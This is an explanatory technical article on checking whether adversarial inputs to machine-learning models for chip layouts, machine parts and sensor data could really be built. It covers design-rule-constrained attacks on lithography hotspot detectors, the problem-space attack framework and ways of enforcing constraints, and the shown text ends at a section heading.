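# How to check that an adversarial input to a manufacturing or engineering model could really be built

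## Why an adversarial chip layout or machine part differs from an adversarial image

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer about it. The best-known examples are photographs, such as an altered picture that still plainly shows a horse but that the model labels an aeroplane. Engineers also train models on designs for things a factory will make and on measurements from inside a plant. Such a model may predict whether a chip layout will print without defects, whether a circuit's wires will fit, how much stress a machine part will bear, or whether a set of sensor readings is normal.

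The design object is the layout, circuit, part or plant state, and its features are the numbers that go into the model. Changing the numbers is easy, but the changed numbers may not correspond to any object, a problem that rarely arises with photographs. An adversarial input is realisable only if it corresponds to an object that a factory could make, or a state that could occur, with the properties the attacker claims for it.

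### How the attack works on images

An image classifier turns a list of pixel values $x$ into a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the scores disagree with the correct label $y$. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ to determine which way to adjust them. An attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to $x$ instead. This gradient, $\nabla_x J$, has one component per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

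Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the effect. They searched for the smallest change $r$ that makes a network assign $x + r$ to a chosen wrong label, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried. In one batch of examples the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

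$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. In one photographic example, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. To get a particular wrong label, an attacker instead subtracts the gradient of that label's loss. To make the total change smaller, an attacker takes many little steps.

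Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that such small changes can fool a network because their effects add up. They used a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs (roughly a small colour photograph), an average weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the sum rises by 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel. When Szegedy's team added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right, but it got none of the adversarial digits right.

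Whether real networks fail for this reason is less certain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the original and altered images lay in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bent more along the attack direction than along a random one. These measurements count against the linear account, although the attack still works. The weakness is not limited to early networks, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

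Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which often include the model's confidence, so they try changes and keep those that move the confidence in the desired direction. They can also attack their own network and hope that the same inputs fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that this sometimes works. Across six digit classifiers, inputs made to fool one fooled another in 2% to 87% of cases.

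### How light prints a chip layout

The case that researchers have worked out in most detail comes from chipmaking. A layout is a drawing, layer by layer, of the shapes that make up a chip. To put a layer on a silicon wafer, the factory shines light through a photomask that carries the shapes and onto a light-sensitive film, the photoresist. *LithoSAGE* (2026), a paper on learned lithography simulators, divides the physics into an optical part, in which the mask and the light source determine the intensity of light in the resist, and a chemical part, in which the resist turns that intensity into a printed pattern. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, write the intensity at a point $r$ as, in simplified notation,

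$$I(r) = \sum_k \lambda_k \,\big|(M \otimes \Phi_k)(r)\big|^2$$

where $M$ is the light leaving the mask, the functions $\Phi_k$ describe how the optics smear it, and $\lambda_k$ are weights. After a further blur for the chemistry, the edge of the printed shape lies where the result crosses a threshold. The smearing mixes each shape with its neighbours, and the squaring lets their contributions reinforce or cancel one another. So a shape that prints well in one place can print badly in another, with different shapes around it.

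The shapes on modern chips are much smaller than the wavelength of the light used to print them, and slight drifts in focus or exposure can spoil them. A pattern that is likely to print with defects is called a hotspot. The usual measure of printing accuracy is edge placement error, which *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines as the distance between the intended and printed edges, measured at right angles to the edge. In *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied vias, the small vertical connections between metal layers, which were 70 nanometres square in their data. They measured the error at the middle of each side of a via and called the whole layout clip a hotspot if any error exceeded 2 nanometres.

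Engineers have two main remedies. They can reshape the mask so that its distortions cancel those of the optics (optical proximity correction), or they can add assist features, which are small extra shapes that change the light falling on their neighbours but are meant not to print. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, two vias print as little more than dots without assist features and come out close to the drawing with them. However, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used no assist features in their experiments, because even at the smallest width the mask rules allowed, the features might have printed. Repairing one hotspot can also create a new violation elsewhere, as Li and colleagues point out.

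*Enhancing Layout Hotspot Detection Efficiency with YOLOv8 and PCA-Guided Augmentation* (2024) describes the design rule check as the traditional way to find hotspots. A design rule is a geometric limit, such as a minimum spacing between shapes, and the check tests the layout against every such rule. A layout that passes is called rule-clean, but it may still print badly. Liu's team removed from their layouts every via that broke a design rule, inserted assist features with a commercial tool, and then simulated the printing. About a third of the clips (3,615 of 10,403) were still hotspots.

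Simulation catches these, but it takes a lot of computing. Mukhopadhyay's team, from NVIDIA and the research institute IMEC, call computational lithography the largest computing workload in chipmaking. They estimate that correcting the masks for 30 full layers a day would take 40,690 conventional servers drawing 37.6 megawatts. NVIDIA sells the processors that would replace those servers, so the figure deserves some caution, but nobody seems to dispute that the simulation is slow. A faster alternative is a surrogate, a learned model that stands in for the simulation. The designer simulates some thousands of clips once, trains a neural network on the results to tell hotspots from the rest, and then gets each new answer almost immediately. An older shortcut, matching new layouts against a library of known bad patterns, is also fast but cannot find bad patterns missing from the library.

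The two networks that Liu's team trained each missed more than a quarter of the hotspots in the test data even without an attack. When someone claims that an attack broke a detector, it helps to know how often the detector failed without one.

### Where the image recipe fails

Suppose an attacker runs the one-step method on one of these clips. The clip is an image of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each covering one square nanometre, with the value 1 where there is a shape and 0 where there is none. The attack raises an empty pixel from 0 to 0.007, but a mask cannot contain 0.7% of a shape. Rounding each pixel to the nearest whole number restores the original layout.

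Flipping a single pixel from 0 to 1 doesn't work either, because it creates a speck one nanometre across, which no set of design rules permits. The smallest assist feature that Liu's team allowed was 40 nanometres square, so the smallest legal addition flips 1,600 pixels from 0 to 1 at once. This makes the gradient a less reliable guide, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, and a jump from 0 to 1 is the largest change a pixel can undergo. The spot that looks best by the gradient may not be the best once the shape is there. The limit $\epsilon$ also loses its meaning, so attackers count the added shapes or measure their area instead.

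Pan, Chang and colleagues, in *Robustify ML-Based Lithography Hotspot Detectors*, say the method used to attack images is infeasible in lithography because layout patterns are binary and must follow design rules. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Attacking a CNN-based Layout Hotspot Detector Using Group Gradient Method*, argue that hotspot detectors are still vulnerable, since an attacker can insert or remove whole assist features that obey the rules.

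Even when a change is legal, there remains the harder problem of knowing the correct answer for the altered input. A person can look at an altered photograph and see that it still shows a horse, but nobody can tell by eye whether the edge of a via in a layout will land within 2 nanometres of its target. The early work on images also assumed that a change too small to notice does not turn one kind of object into another, which is nearly always true of photographs. In a layout, a small change may well alter the correct answer, because assist features are designed to change what prints. An attacker who adds one to hide a hotspot may accidentally fix the hotspot, which makes the network's new answer, "no hotspot", correct.

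To find the true outcome, whatever the attacked network's output, someone has to run a process model, which is a physics-based simulation of the manufacturing process, or print the pattern and measure it. Checking an attack therefore brings back the slow computation that the network was meant to avoid. It also requires information that is often missing. Liu's team made their own layouts because the widely used data from a 2012 design-automation contest included neither design rules nor simulation settings.

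A machine part is easier to alter than a chip layout. Its shape can vary continuously, so a small step along the gradient gives a slightly different shape, though possibly one that no workshop can produce. The part is just as hard to judge by eye, because the stress inside it is as invisible as the diffraction around a via.

### Vendors, testers and optimisers

The attacker in the lithography papers is usually a dishonest vendor who sells finished blocks of layout to chip designers. The buyer runs a neural hotspot detector over the block as a quick quality test. The vendor knows that the block has hotspots and, instead of fixing them, adds a few assist features that change the detector's answer. Liu and colleagues suggest two motives, profit from the skipped work and sabotage. The buyer finds out when the chips come back defective, or wastes engineers' time on an unsound design.

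Pan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues describe the same scenario, and none of the three papers reports an actual case of it. The scenario requires a buyer who accepts the network's "no hotspot" result as final and skips the simulation. The vendor also needs access to the detector, either through a copy, which includes the weights, or through a cloud service, which only accepts queries. Yang and colleagues argue that their white-box attack matters in both situations because adversarial inputs carry over between networks. This carry-over varied widely among the digit classifiers, so it needs to be tested for each pair of detectors.

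An engineer can openly use the same methods to learn how far to trust a detector. The engineer has the weights and usually the simulator too. The altered layouts show where the detector fails and can be added to its training data. In the procedure Liu's team uses, the defender simulates each altered layout to check that it is still a hotspot before adding it to the training set with that label. Without this check, a clip whose hotspot the attack had removed would be mislabeled.

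A design optimiser can find inputs that a model gets badly wrong even when there is no attacker. Optimisers often search for the shape or setting that scores best on a surrogate. The surrogate's prediction is $\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x)$, where $f$ is the true value of, say, the stress in a part and $e$ is the surrogate's error. A search for the lowest $\hat f$ favours designs with low stress, but it equally favours designs whose stress the surrogate badly underestimates, which tend to lie where the training data were thin. Such a design is not an adversarial input in the strict sense, because nobody changed the input to cause a mistake, but it does the same harm.

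Several engineering papers describe this. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of tiny inductors for chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target on the surrogate but misses it by a wide margin in the electromagnetic simulation, even though the surrogate was accurate on held-out test data. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) describes three-dimensional shapes that drift during optimisation into invalid forms that the surrogate wrongly scores highly. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) warns that a generated laser pulse can act as an adversarial example for the surrogate. It also shows that a pulse's apparent error and true error differ by no more than the surrogate's own error at that pulse, but this bound is loose where the surrogate's error is large.

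*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) measures this effect in power modules, the packages that hold high-current electronic switches. In the first round, the designs that the optimisers picked for the lowest stress in the ceramic also had the most over-optimistic predictions, with an error of about a quarter. The researchers simulated the chosen designs and added the results to the training data. After they had done this twice, most of the error at the best compromise designs was gone. Some of the apparent surrogate error may come from the simulation, because the simulated stress for some designs moved by up to about 16% when the researchers changed the mesh, the grid of small elements into which the simulation divides the part.

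A vendor, a tester and an optimiser all start from a model output that looks good. For a hotspot detector, this means the answer changes from "hotspot" to "no hotspot" after a change to the layout. The new layout may be one that no factory would accept, one that the change has repaired, or one that would still carry its defect into production. To count a fooled model as a real failure, someone must show that the layout could be manufactured and still has the defect.

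## Writing down what makes a changed input buildable

Someone who claims to have fooled a hotspot detector with an altered layout is making several claims at once, and any of them can fail while the rest hold. It helps to write each one down as a test:

1. The features correspond to some design object.
2. The object passes the design rules, or whatever limits its field imposes.
3. The object keeps its function.
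4. The object's true outcome contradicts the model's answer.
5. Someone with the access that the attack assumes could make the change.
6. The change survives later processing steps.

This order saves work because running a process model is the slow step, and the earlier checks rule out layouts that a factory would refuse or that no longer contain the right circuit. The tests for access and later processing come last because they depend on who the attacker is. A researcher who warns about dishonest vendors needs them, but they are optional for an engineer looking for weak spots in her own detector.

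The standard definition of an adversarial input covers very little of this. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review*, give it as $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$ and $f(x') \neq y$. The altered input $x'$ lies close to the original $x$, and the model's answer differs from $y$. But $y$ is the correct answer for the original. With photographs this makes no difference. In a loan application, one of their examples, changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single field, and the lender then probably refuses the loan, rightly. The formula counts that as a successful attack, although the model has made no mistake. For a design object the condition should be

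$$f(\varphi(z')) \neq y(z')$$

where $z'$ is the changed object, $\varphi$ computes its features, and $y(z')$ is the true outcome for the changed object itself.

### Features that belong to no object

The detectors that Liu and colleagues attacked show how the first test can fail. Before the layout image reaches these networks, a preprocessing step cuts its 2,000 by 2,000 pixels into 400 square blocks and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The smaller of the two networks receives only the 32 coarsest of each block's 10,000 coefficients, so its input is 12,800 numbers instead of four million pixels.

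An attacker who changes those 12,800 numbers cannot convert them back into a layout. Many layouts share the same features because the transform discards some coefficients, and most combinations of features match no layout because they would require pixels that are neither 0 nor 1. Even a black-and-white image that matched might still break the design rules. Liu's team avoided this problem by building the transform into the network as an extra first layer, so that the gradient reaches the pixels and the attacker can change the layout directly.

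Editing the layout gives the attacker less control over the features than editing them directly. Suppose the attacker wants to raise one coefficient in one block. Adding the smallest legal assist feature, a square, within that block raises the coarsest coefficient (the sum of the block's pixels) by 1,600 and changes the other 31 by amounts that depend on the square's position. The attacker can choose that position but can't set each coefficient separately.

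### The problem-space framework

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave such unwanted changes a name, side-effect features. These are features that change only because the attacker had to satisfy some constraint on the object. Their paper is about malicious Android apps, where the same difficulty arises, and it offers a general vocabulary for attacks on real objects. The problem space is the set of objects (apps, documents, layouts), and a transformation $T$ turns an object $z$ into another object $T(z)$. An attacker has to specify four things in advance:

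- The available transformations, $\mathcal{T}$. The Android attack may add code to an app but never remove any.
- The preserved semantics, $\Upsilon$, meaning what the object must still do. They define this as a suite of automated tests that must give the same result before and after the change, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.
- Plausibility, $\Pi$, a set of checks, usually manual, that the object would look genuine to a person who inspects it.
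- Robustness to preprocessing, $\Lambda$, a list of operations, such as the removal of unused code, that must leave the changed object as it is: $A(T(z)) = T(z)$ for every $A$ in $\Lambda$.

Together these make up the constraint set $\Gamma$. The attack is then the problem

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; f_t\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) = f_t(x + \delta^* + \eta) \quad \text{subject to } T(z) \models \Gamma$$

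Here $f_t$ is negative when the model gives the answer $t$ that the attacker wants, $x$ is the original features, $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker would ideally make to them, and $\eta$ is the side effects.

The side effects may help or hurt the attack. In the Android attack, the attacker copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one to make it look harmless. Each piece brings its dependencies, some of which may look malicious to the classifier. So Pierazzi's team measured the side effects in advance. For each of the 500 features that most strongly suggested a harmless app, they extracted up to five pieces of code, then discarded any that made an app look more malicious overall. Using the remaining pieces, they evaded the classifier with every malicious app that their software could process without an error.

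They also proved two results about when an attack on the features carries over to objects. Let $\Omega$ be the part of the constraints that can be expressed in terms of features alone. If no change allowed by $\Omega$ fools the model, then no valid change to the object will fool it either. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every feature change that $\Omega$ allows, exactly and with a valid transformation. This condition is nearly met for photographs, where an attacker can set each pixel independently, but not for a layout whose features come from a cosine transform. An attack on features alone is therefore useful mainly as a screen. A proof that no such attack exists within $\Omega$ would show that no valid change to the object fools the model. A gradient search that finds no attack is weaker evidence, since it may have missed one, and a successful search only gives the attacker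 a reason to look for an object.

The framework needs some adjustment for manufacturing. In malware, the function that the attacker has to preserve is also the harm, since the malicious code must still run. Pierazzi and colleagues guaranteed this by putting the added code behind a condition that never comes true, so it affects the classifier and does nothing else. An assist feature can't be isolated this way, because it changes the light on its neighbours as soon as it is on the mask. For a layout, "preserved semantics" therefore has to become two separate tests. The first checks whether the circuit is still the same, which is easy if the vias have not moved. The second checks whether the defect is still there, which requires a process model.

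The condition on preprocessing is also too strict. Optical proximity correction reshapes what is on the mask, so hardly any layout would satisfy $A(T(z)) = T(z)$. A more useful condition is that the defect is still there after the processing and, if the detector runs afterwards, that the detector still misses it. In the dishonest-vendor scenario, the vendor delivers a layout with its assist features already in place. If the buyer replaces those features before running the detector, the attack is removed with them. If the factory replaces them after the detector has approved the layout, someone has to simulate the new mask to find out what will print. The attack rules from Liu's team do not cover this step. Pierazzi and colleagues found the same gap in other fields. Of the eleven attacks they compared, several did not explicitly address preprocessing, and one on Windows programs would fail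 if a filter trimmed redundant bytes from the end of the file.

Plausibility matters to the vendor, who needs the buyer not to notice anything odd. A tester or an optimiser can ignore it.

### Four rules for one small rectangle

For layouts, most of $\Gamma$ consists of geometry that a short program can check. Liu's team allowed an attacker to add assist features under four rules, and Pan and colleagues later adopted the same four:

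- The new shape goes on the assist-feature layer and nowhere else.
- It is a rectangle 40 nanometres wide and 40 to 90 nanometres long, in steps of 1 nanometre, and it may lie horizontally or vertically.
- It is at least 40 nanometres from every other assist feature, in a straight line.
- It does not overlap the forbidden zone around any via, a square whose edges lie 100 nanometres outside the via's own edges.

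Take a via that occupies 0 to 70 nanometres in both directions. Its forbidden zone runs from −100 to 170 each way, a square 270 nanometres on a side. An existing assist feature covers 200 to 240 horizontally and 0 to 40 vertically. The attacker wants to add a rectangle that covers 270 to 330 horizontally and 70 to 110 vertically. It is 40 nanometres wide and 60 long, which is a legal size, and it lies well outside the forbidden zone. The gap to the existing feature is 30 nanometres in each direction, so the nearest corners are

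$$d = \sqrt{30^2 + 30^2} \approx 42.4 \text{ nanometres}$$

apart. That exceeds 40, and the placement is legal.

A common shortcut avoids computing distances but gives the opposite answer. The program draws a border 40 nanometres wide around the new rectangle and rejects the placement if anything already lies inside the enlarged rectangle. This amounts to measuring the larger of the two gaps (the Chebyshev distance), which here is 30 nanometres, so the program rejects the shape. Pan and colleagues say they use this distance as an approximation to make the legal region easier to compute. Liu's search routine looks for occupied pixels in the candidate shape and "its surrounding 40 nm", which appears to be the same test.

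Any placement that passes the square test also passes the real rule, because the larger gap is never greater than the straight-line distance. However, the test also rejects some legal positions at the corners. For the two rectangles above, it rules out about 1,370 extra positions on a 1-nanometre grid, or roughly 5% more than the rule itself forbids. This doesn't affect a claim that a given adversarial layout obeys the rules, but it weakens a claim that a detector withstands every legal attack, because nobody has tried the corner positions. The same applies to other simplifications in Liu's experiments, which used six of the 51 permitted lengths, placed all rectangles horizontally and moved them in steps of 40 nanometres.

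The forbidden zone needs the opposite treatment because the rule defines it as a square. A rectangle offset from a via by 90 nanometres both horizontally and vertically is 127 nanometres away in a straight line, but it is still illegal because it lies inside the square.

Pan's team also let the attacker delete existing assist features. A deletion can never violate these four rules, so the attacker may delete any of them. None of the rules covers whether an added feature will itself print and leave an unwanted hole in the chip. The limits on its size presumably make that unlikely, but only a simulation can confirm it.

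### When nobody has the rules

Liu's team also tried their attack on the ICCAD 2012 contest data, which lack a rule deck (the factory's list of design rules), so they inferred some rules from the layouts. The attacker could add only four kinds of shape that already occurred in the data: a square, a rectangle, a zigzag and a T. Each added shape had to stay at least 45 nanometres from its surroundings, line up with existing shapes and keep out of a 100-nanometre border at the edge of the clip.

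The detector recognised 164 of the 177 hotspots in the test data (92.7%) and 98.5% of the other clips. The attack made it miss 127 of those 164 hotspots (77.4%), which shows that high accuracy on ordinary layouts does not imply resistance to altered ones.

It is harder to say how many of the 127 are realisable. They obey the inferred rules, but a real deck may contain limits that nobody could infer from a collection of clips. We also don't know whether the hotspots remain, because the data lack simulation settings too. Liu and colleagues argue from their experience with the vias that such small changes are unlikely to have fixed the hotspots. But in the via experiment, simulation showed that a minority of the successful attacks had removed the defect, even though the added features covered at most 0.5% of the clip on average. In the contest data the additions covered 2.1% and were ordinary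 patterns meant to print. The verified success rate could be anywhere from zero to 77.4%.

### Constraints learned from data

When rules are missing, one option is to learn them from examples of valid objects. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues did this for network traffic records and web pages in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), using a method by Leslie Valiant. The method starts with every possible constraint of a certain form and deletes each one that a genuine record violates. For example, if each record has two yes-or-no entries and the data contain only (no, no) and (yes, yes), the remaining constraints amount to "both entries are the same".

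That may be a law of the domain, or the other combinations may be rare and nobody recorded one. A set of constraints is sound if everything it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts everything that is valid. The square-buffer test for assist features is sound but not complete. Learned constraints are usually neither sound nor complete. Sheatsley's team showed that the strictest version of their method only memorises the training data, and they chose the most permissive version to give the attacker the benefit of the doubt. Even so, the constraints they learned from the traffic data rejected almost 2% of held-out genuine records.

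*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a more forgiving kind, the denial constraint, which lists conditions that cannot all hold together. For instance, a web page cannot have only empty links while a fifth of its links lead to other sites. *CaFA* keeps a constraint even if up to 1% of the training data break it, so that a useful rule is not discarded because of one corrupt record. To measure soundness, it proposes taking a genuine record, changing it to break a rule that an expert knows to be true, and checking whether the changed record violates the learned constraints. An engineer could do the same with a few known laws of a plant before trusting constraints mined from its logs.

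Neither method looks usable on layouts. The running time of Valiant's method grows exponentially with the number of features, and Sheatsley's team had to cut the traffic data from 41 features to 11, which lowered the accuracy of their models from 77% to 70%. A detector with 12,800 inputs has far too many for this method, and a table of a dozen sensor readings is a more realistic use.

### Do strict constraints protect a model?

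Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that enforcing learned constraints on inputs makes a model somewhat harder to attack. Up to 82% of the adversarial records that a standard gradient attack produced broke the constraints. When the researchers forced these records to comply, the model's accuracy rose by as much as 34%.

Part of this gain comes from how they counted. They let a solver change up to a fifth of a record's features to make it comply, and if the solver failed, they scored the record as correctly classified. On the web-page data, the solver failed for about 40% of the records from the standard attack. They then tried their own attack, which changes one feature at a time, and the solver could repair nearly all of its records. So a good share of the apparent protection may come from using an attack poorly suited to the constraints.

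Ben-Tov's team used the same kind of constraints in an attack designed for tables of mixed data. The attack both fooled the model and satisfied the constraints in 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work. They take this as evidence against the idea that constraints make a model robust.

They seem to be mostly right on this point. Constraints can only shrink the set of inputs available to an attacker, so they never make the best possible attack stronger. But an experiment measures one particular search, not the best possible attack, and when that search fails, the cause may be the constraints or the search itself. Evidence from chip design also supports this view. The four assist-feature rules are strict, yet Liu's attack still fooled the smaller network on nearly every hotspot tested.

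In the 87.6% figure, "satisfied the constraints" means the learned constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues themselves argue that constraints of this type let too many impossible records through, so the figure doesn't measure the share of fake web pages that a criminal could actually put online.

### Ways to enforce the constraints

Once the constraints are written down, there are five common ways to make an attack satisfy them, but none of them establishes the true outcome.

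| Method | What the attacker does | What it guarantees | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| List legal moves | Considers only changes that already obey the rules | Every step is legal, but legal changes missing from the list go untried | Layouts and circuits, where changes are discrete |
| Project | Changes features freely, then moves the result to a nearby point that satisfies the constraints | The result is legal if the projection succeeds, but may no longer fool the model | Sensor readings and other tables with explicit equations or logical rules |
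| Penalise violations | Subtracts a cost for broken constraints from the attack's objective | Nothing without a final check | Smooth limits with some tolerance, as on many part shapes |
| Generate and reject | Produces candidates by any method and discards the illegal ones | Survivors are legal, but there may be none | Rule checkers that answer only pass or fail |
| Train a generator | Trains a network to produce altered objects | Nothing without a repair step | Large numbers of attacks on one kind of object |

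Listing legal moves is the natural choice for assist features, and Pierazzi's stock of code pieces is another example of this approach. The attacker never leaves the set of valid objects, but the search can get stuck in one part of it. Sheatsley's team at first enforced their constraints at every step and found that the valid inputs sometimes formed "archipelagos", small islands that a search could not leave. They settled on running the attack first and applying the projection at the end.

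During projection, the solver changes features that the attack had left alone or had set on purpose. Ben-Tov's team limit these changes by looking for the smallest number of features that the solver needs to change. The attacker still has to run the model again afterwards.

A penalty turns the attack into a search for the largest value of $J(x') - \lambda v(x')$, where $J$ is the model's loss, $v$ is the amount by which $x'$ breaks the constraints, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to violations. For the spacing rule for assist features, $v$ could be the shortfall below 40 nanometres. A gap of 39 nanometres then lowers the total very little, so the search may well return it, but a design rule check will reject it. Penalties make more sense where slightly missing a limit does little harm or where a later step can correct it.

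Generating candidates and rejecting the illegal ones requires only a yes-or-no answer on whether each candidate meets the constraints, which helps when a factory will run its rule deck but not disclose it. If a share $p$ of candidates pass, the attacker needs about $1/p$ tries for each legal one. In the worst case that Sheatsley's team measured, 18% passed, so each legal candidate would take between five and six tries on average. If the candidates are layouts with randomly flipped pixels, practically none will pass.

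Trained generators have the weakest record so far. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data. Of the 14 attacks that relied on a trained model, 12 used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce convincing fakes by competing against another. Only one study compared several generators. Even with an added layer that repairs broken linear constraints, most did worse than the best gradient and search attacks.

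Attacks can also combine methods. One attack in the review first runs a quick gradient search with constraints, then runs a slower genetic algorithm only where that search fails. The genetic algorithm creates new candidates from the best ones so far. The reviewers found limited evidence that such combinations consistently beat a strong single method.

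## Generating layout changes that pass the design rules

In 2019 Liu and colleagues published an attack on hotspot detectors that alters a layout only in ways the design rules allow. Yang and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, published a stronger one in 2021. Both attacks choose whole assist features from a set of legal options. The detectors were small networks of that period, so the success rates below may not hold for a detector trained today. The search methods should still work on any network whose gradients an attacker can compute.

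### Carrying the gradient back to the pixels

Liu's team could build the cosine transform into the detector as its first layer because each coefficient is just a weighted sum of pixels. For a block of 100 by 100 pixels,

$$D_{k_1,k_2} = \sum_{n_1=0}^{99}\sum_{n_2=0}^{99} I_{n_1,n_2}\,\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{100}\left(n_1+\tfrac12\right)k_1\right]\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{100}\left(n_2+\tfrac12\right)k_2\right]$$

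where $I_{n_1,n_2}$ is a pixel and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of half-waves that fit across the block in each direction.

A convolutional layer, the basic component of an image network, computes the same kind of sum. It places a grid of weights (a filter) over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, and adds the results. So the team wrote the cosines into filters of 100 by 100 weights and moved the filters 100 pixels at a time, so that each filter covers every block exactly once. The smaller detector needs 32 filters and the larger one 36. The new layer produces the same coefficients as the old preprocessing step, so the detector's outputs don't change, but the attacker can now compute a gradient for every pixel.

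To compute that gradient, the attacker multiplies the loss's sensitivity to each coefficient by the pixel's cosine weight and sums the products. For the coefficient with $k_1 = k_2 = 0$, every weight is 1, so a shape has the same effect on that coefficient wherever it lies in the block. When $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0$, the weights are positive in one half of the block and negative in the other, so moving a shape across the middle reverses the sign of its effect on the coefficient.

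### Ranking whole shapes

If $P$ is the hotspot probability that the detector assigns to a clip, the attack's loss is

$$(1 - P - 1)^2 + P^2 = 2P^2$$

which is the squared distance from a perfect "no hotspot" answer. For each shape that it adds, the white-box attack goes through these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
2. Slide each of the six permitted rectangles over the clip in steps of 40 nanometres, staying 200 nanometres from the border. Skip positions that break the assist-feature rules, and at each remaining one add up the gradients of the pixels the rectangle would cover.
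3. Take the 180 candidates with the most negative sums, insert each into its own copy of the clip, and run the detector on every copy.
4. Keep the candidate that gives the lowest loss.
5. Stop if the hotspot probability is now 0.5 or less. Otherwise start again, up to a limit of 20 shapes.

The sum in step 2 is the rate at which the loss changes when all the rectangle's pixels brighten together. Step 3 is there because this rate can wrongly predict how the loss changes when the pixels jump from 0 to 1.

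Suppose a toy detector computes the score

$$s(a,b) = 5\max(0,\,0.1-a) + 2\max(0,\,1-b) - 1$$

and answers "hotspot" when $s$ is positive. Here $a$ is the brightness of the pixels in one candidate shape, A, and $b$ is the same for another, B. A brightness of 0 means that the shape is absent, and 1 means that it is there. Neural networks commonly contain terms of the form $\max(0,\cdot)$.

With neither shape present, the score is 1.5. Its slope is −5 in $a$ and −2 in $b$, so an attacker who follows the gradient would insert A. But A's term reaches zero at a brightness of 0.1, and brightening the shape further doesn't lower the score. Inserting A therefore lowers the score only to 1.0, which still means "hotspot", while inserting B lowers it to −0.5 and changes the answer. An attacker can discover this by testing both shapes.

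Re-testing fewer candidates is faster but raises the risk of missing a good shape. Liu and colleagues state that 180 is about 11% of the candidates on average, which implies roughly 1,600 legal combinations of position and length per clip.

### Trying every legal position

The black-box attack has no gradient to narrow the search, so it inserts every legal shape at every legal position, runs the detector on each result, keeps the best one and repeats the process for the next shape. This is the same as the white-box attack with every candidate re-tested. It also needs a detector that outputs its confidence, because nearly all of the 1,600 variants would get the same "hotspot" label, and the label alone wouldn't show which shape had helped most.

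Liu's team altered only hotspots that the detector had recognised, and they counted a success whenever its answer changed to "no hotspot". These raw success rates may include altered clips that are no longer hotspots.

| Attack | Detector | Clips attacked | Raw success rate | Shapes added (average) | Area added (average) | Time per clip (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Smaller | 500 | 99.7% | 5.3 | 0.3% | 8.6 s |
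| White-box | Larger | 500 | 85.5% | 8.3 | 0.5% | 45.1 s |
| Black-box | Smaller | 150 | 99.7% | 4.1 | 0.3% | 350.5 s |
| Black-box | Larger | 150 | 93.3% | 7.3 | 0.5% | 677.3 s |

The rates don't quite match the counts. The paper gives 498 successes for the first row, which is 99.6% of 500, and no whole number out of 150 comes to 99.7%. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

Many clips needed only a few added shapes. About 13% of the successful white-box attacks on the smaller detector used one added shape, and half used four or fewer. On the larger detector, 10% used one and half used seven or fewer.

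Before the attack, the smaller detector found 71% of the hotspots in the test data and the larger one found 72%. If the attack worked as well on all these hotspots, the smaller detector would find well under 1% and the larger one about 10%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger network resists better because it has learned more about what makes a hotspot. That may be part of the reason, but the gap between the two detectors shrinks from 14.2 points under the white-box attack to 6.4 under the black-box attack. More than half of the larger network's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from good shapes that the gradient ranking missed, though the exact share is uncertain because the black-box test used only 150 clips.

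The paper reports that the black-box attack takes about 10 times as long, but its timings show a factor of 41 for the smaller detector and 15 for the larger. Extra detector runs explain only part of this slowdown, since the black-box attack needs about seven times as many on the smaller detector. The rest may come from computing the cosine transform separately for every candidate.

Liu and colleagues also claim that trying every position guarantees the highest success rate possible on their grid. This is true only when adding one shape, because the best single shape may not be part of the best pair. About 1,600 candidates form about 1.3 million pairs, but the black-box attack has tested only about 3,200 layouts by the time it places its second shape.

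### Giving every legal change a weight

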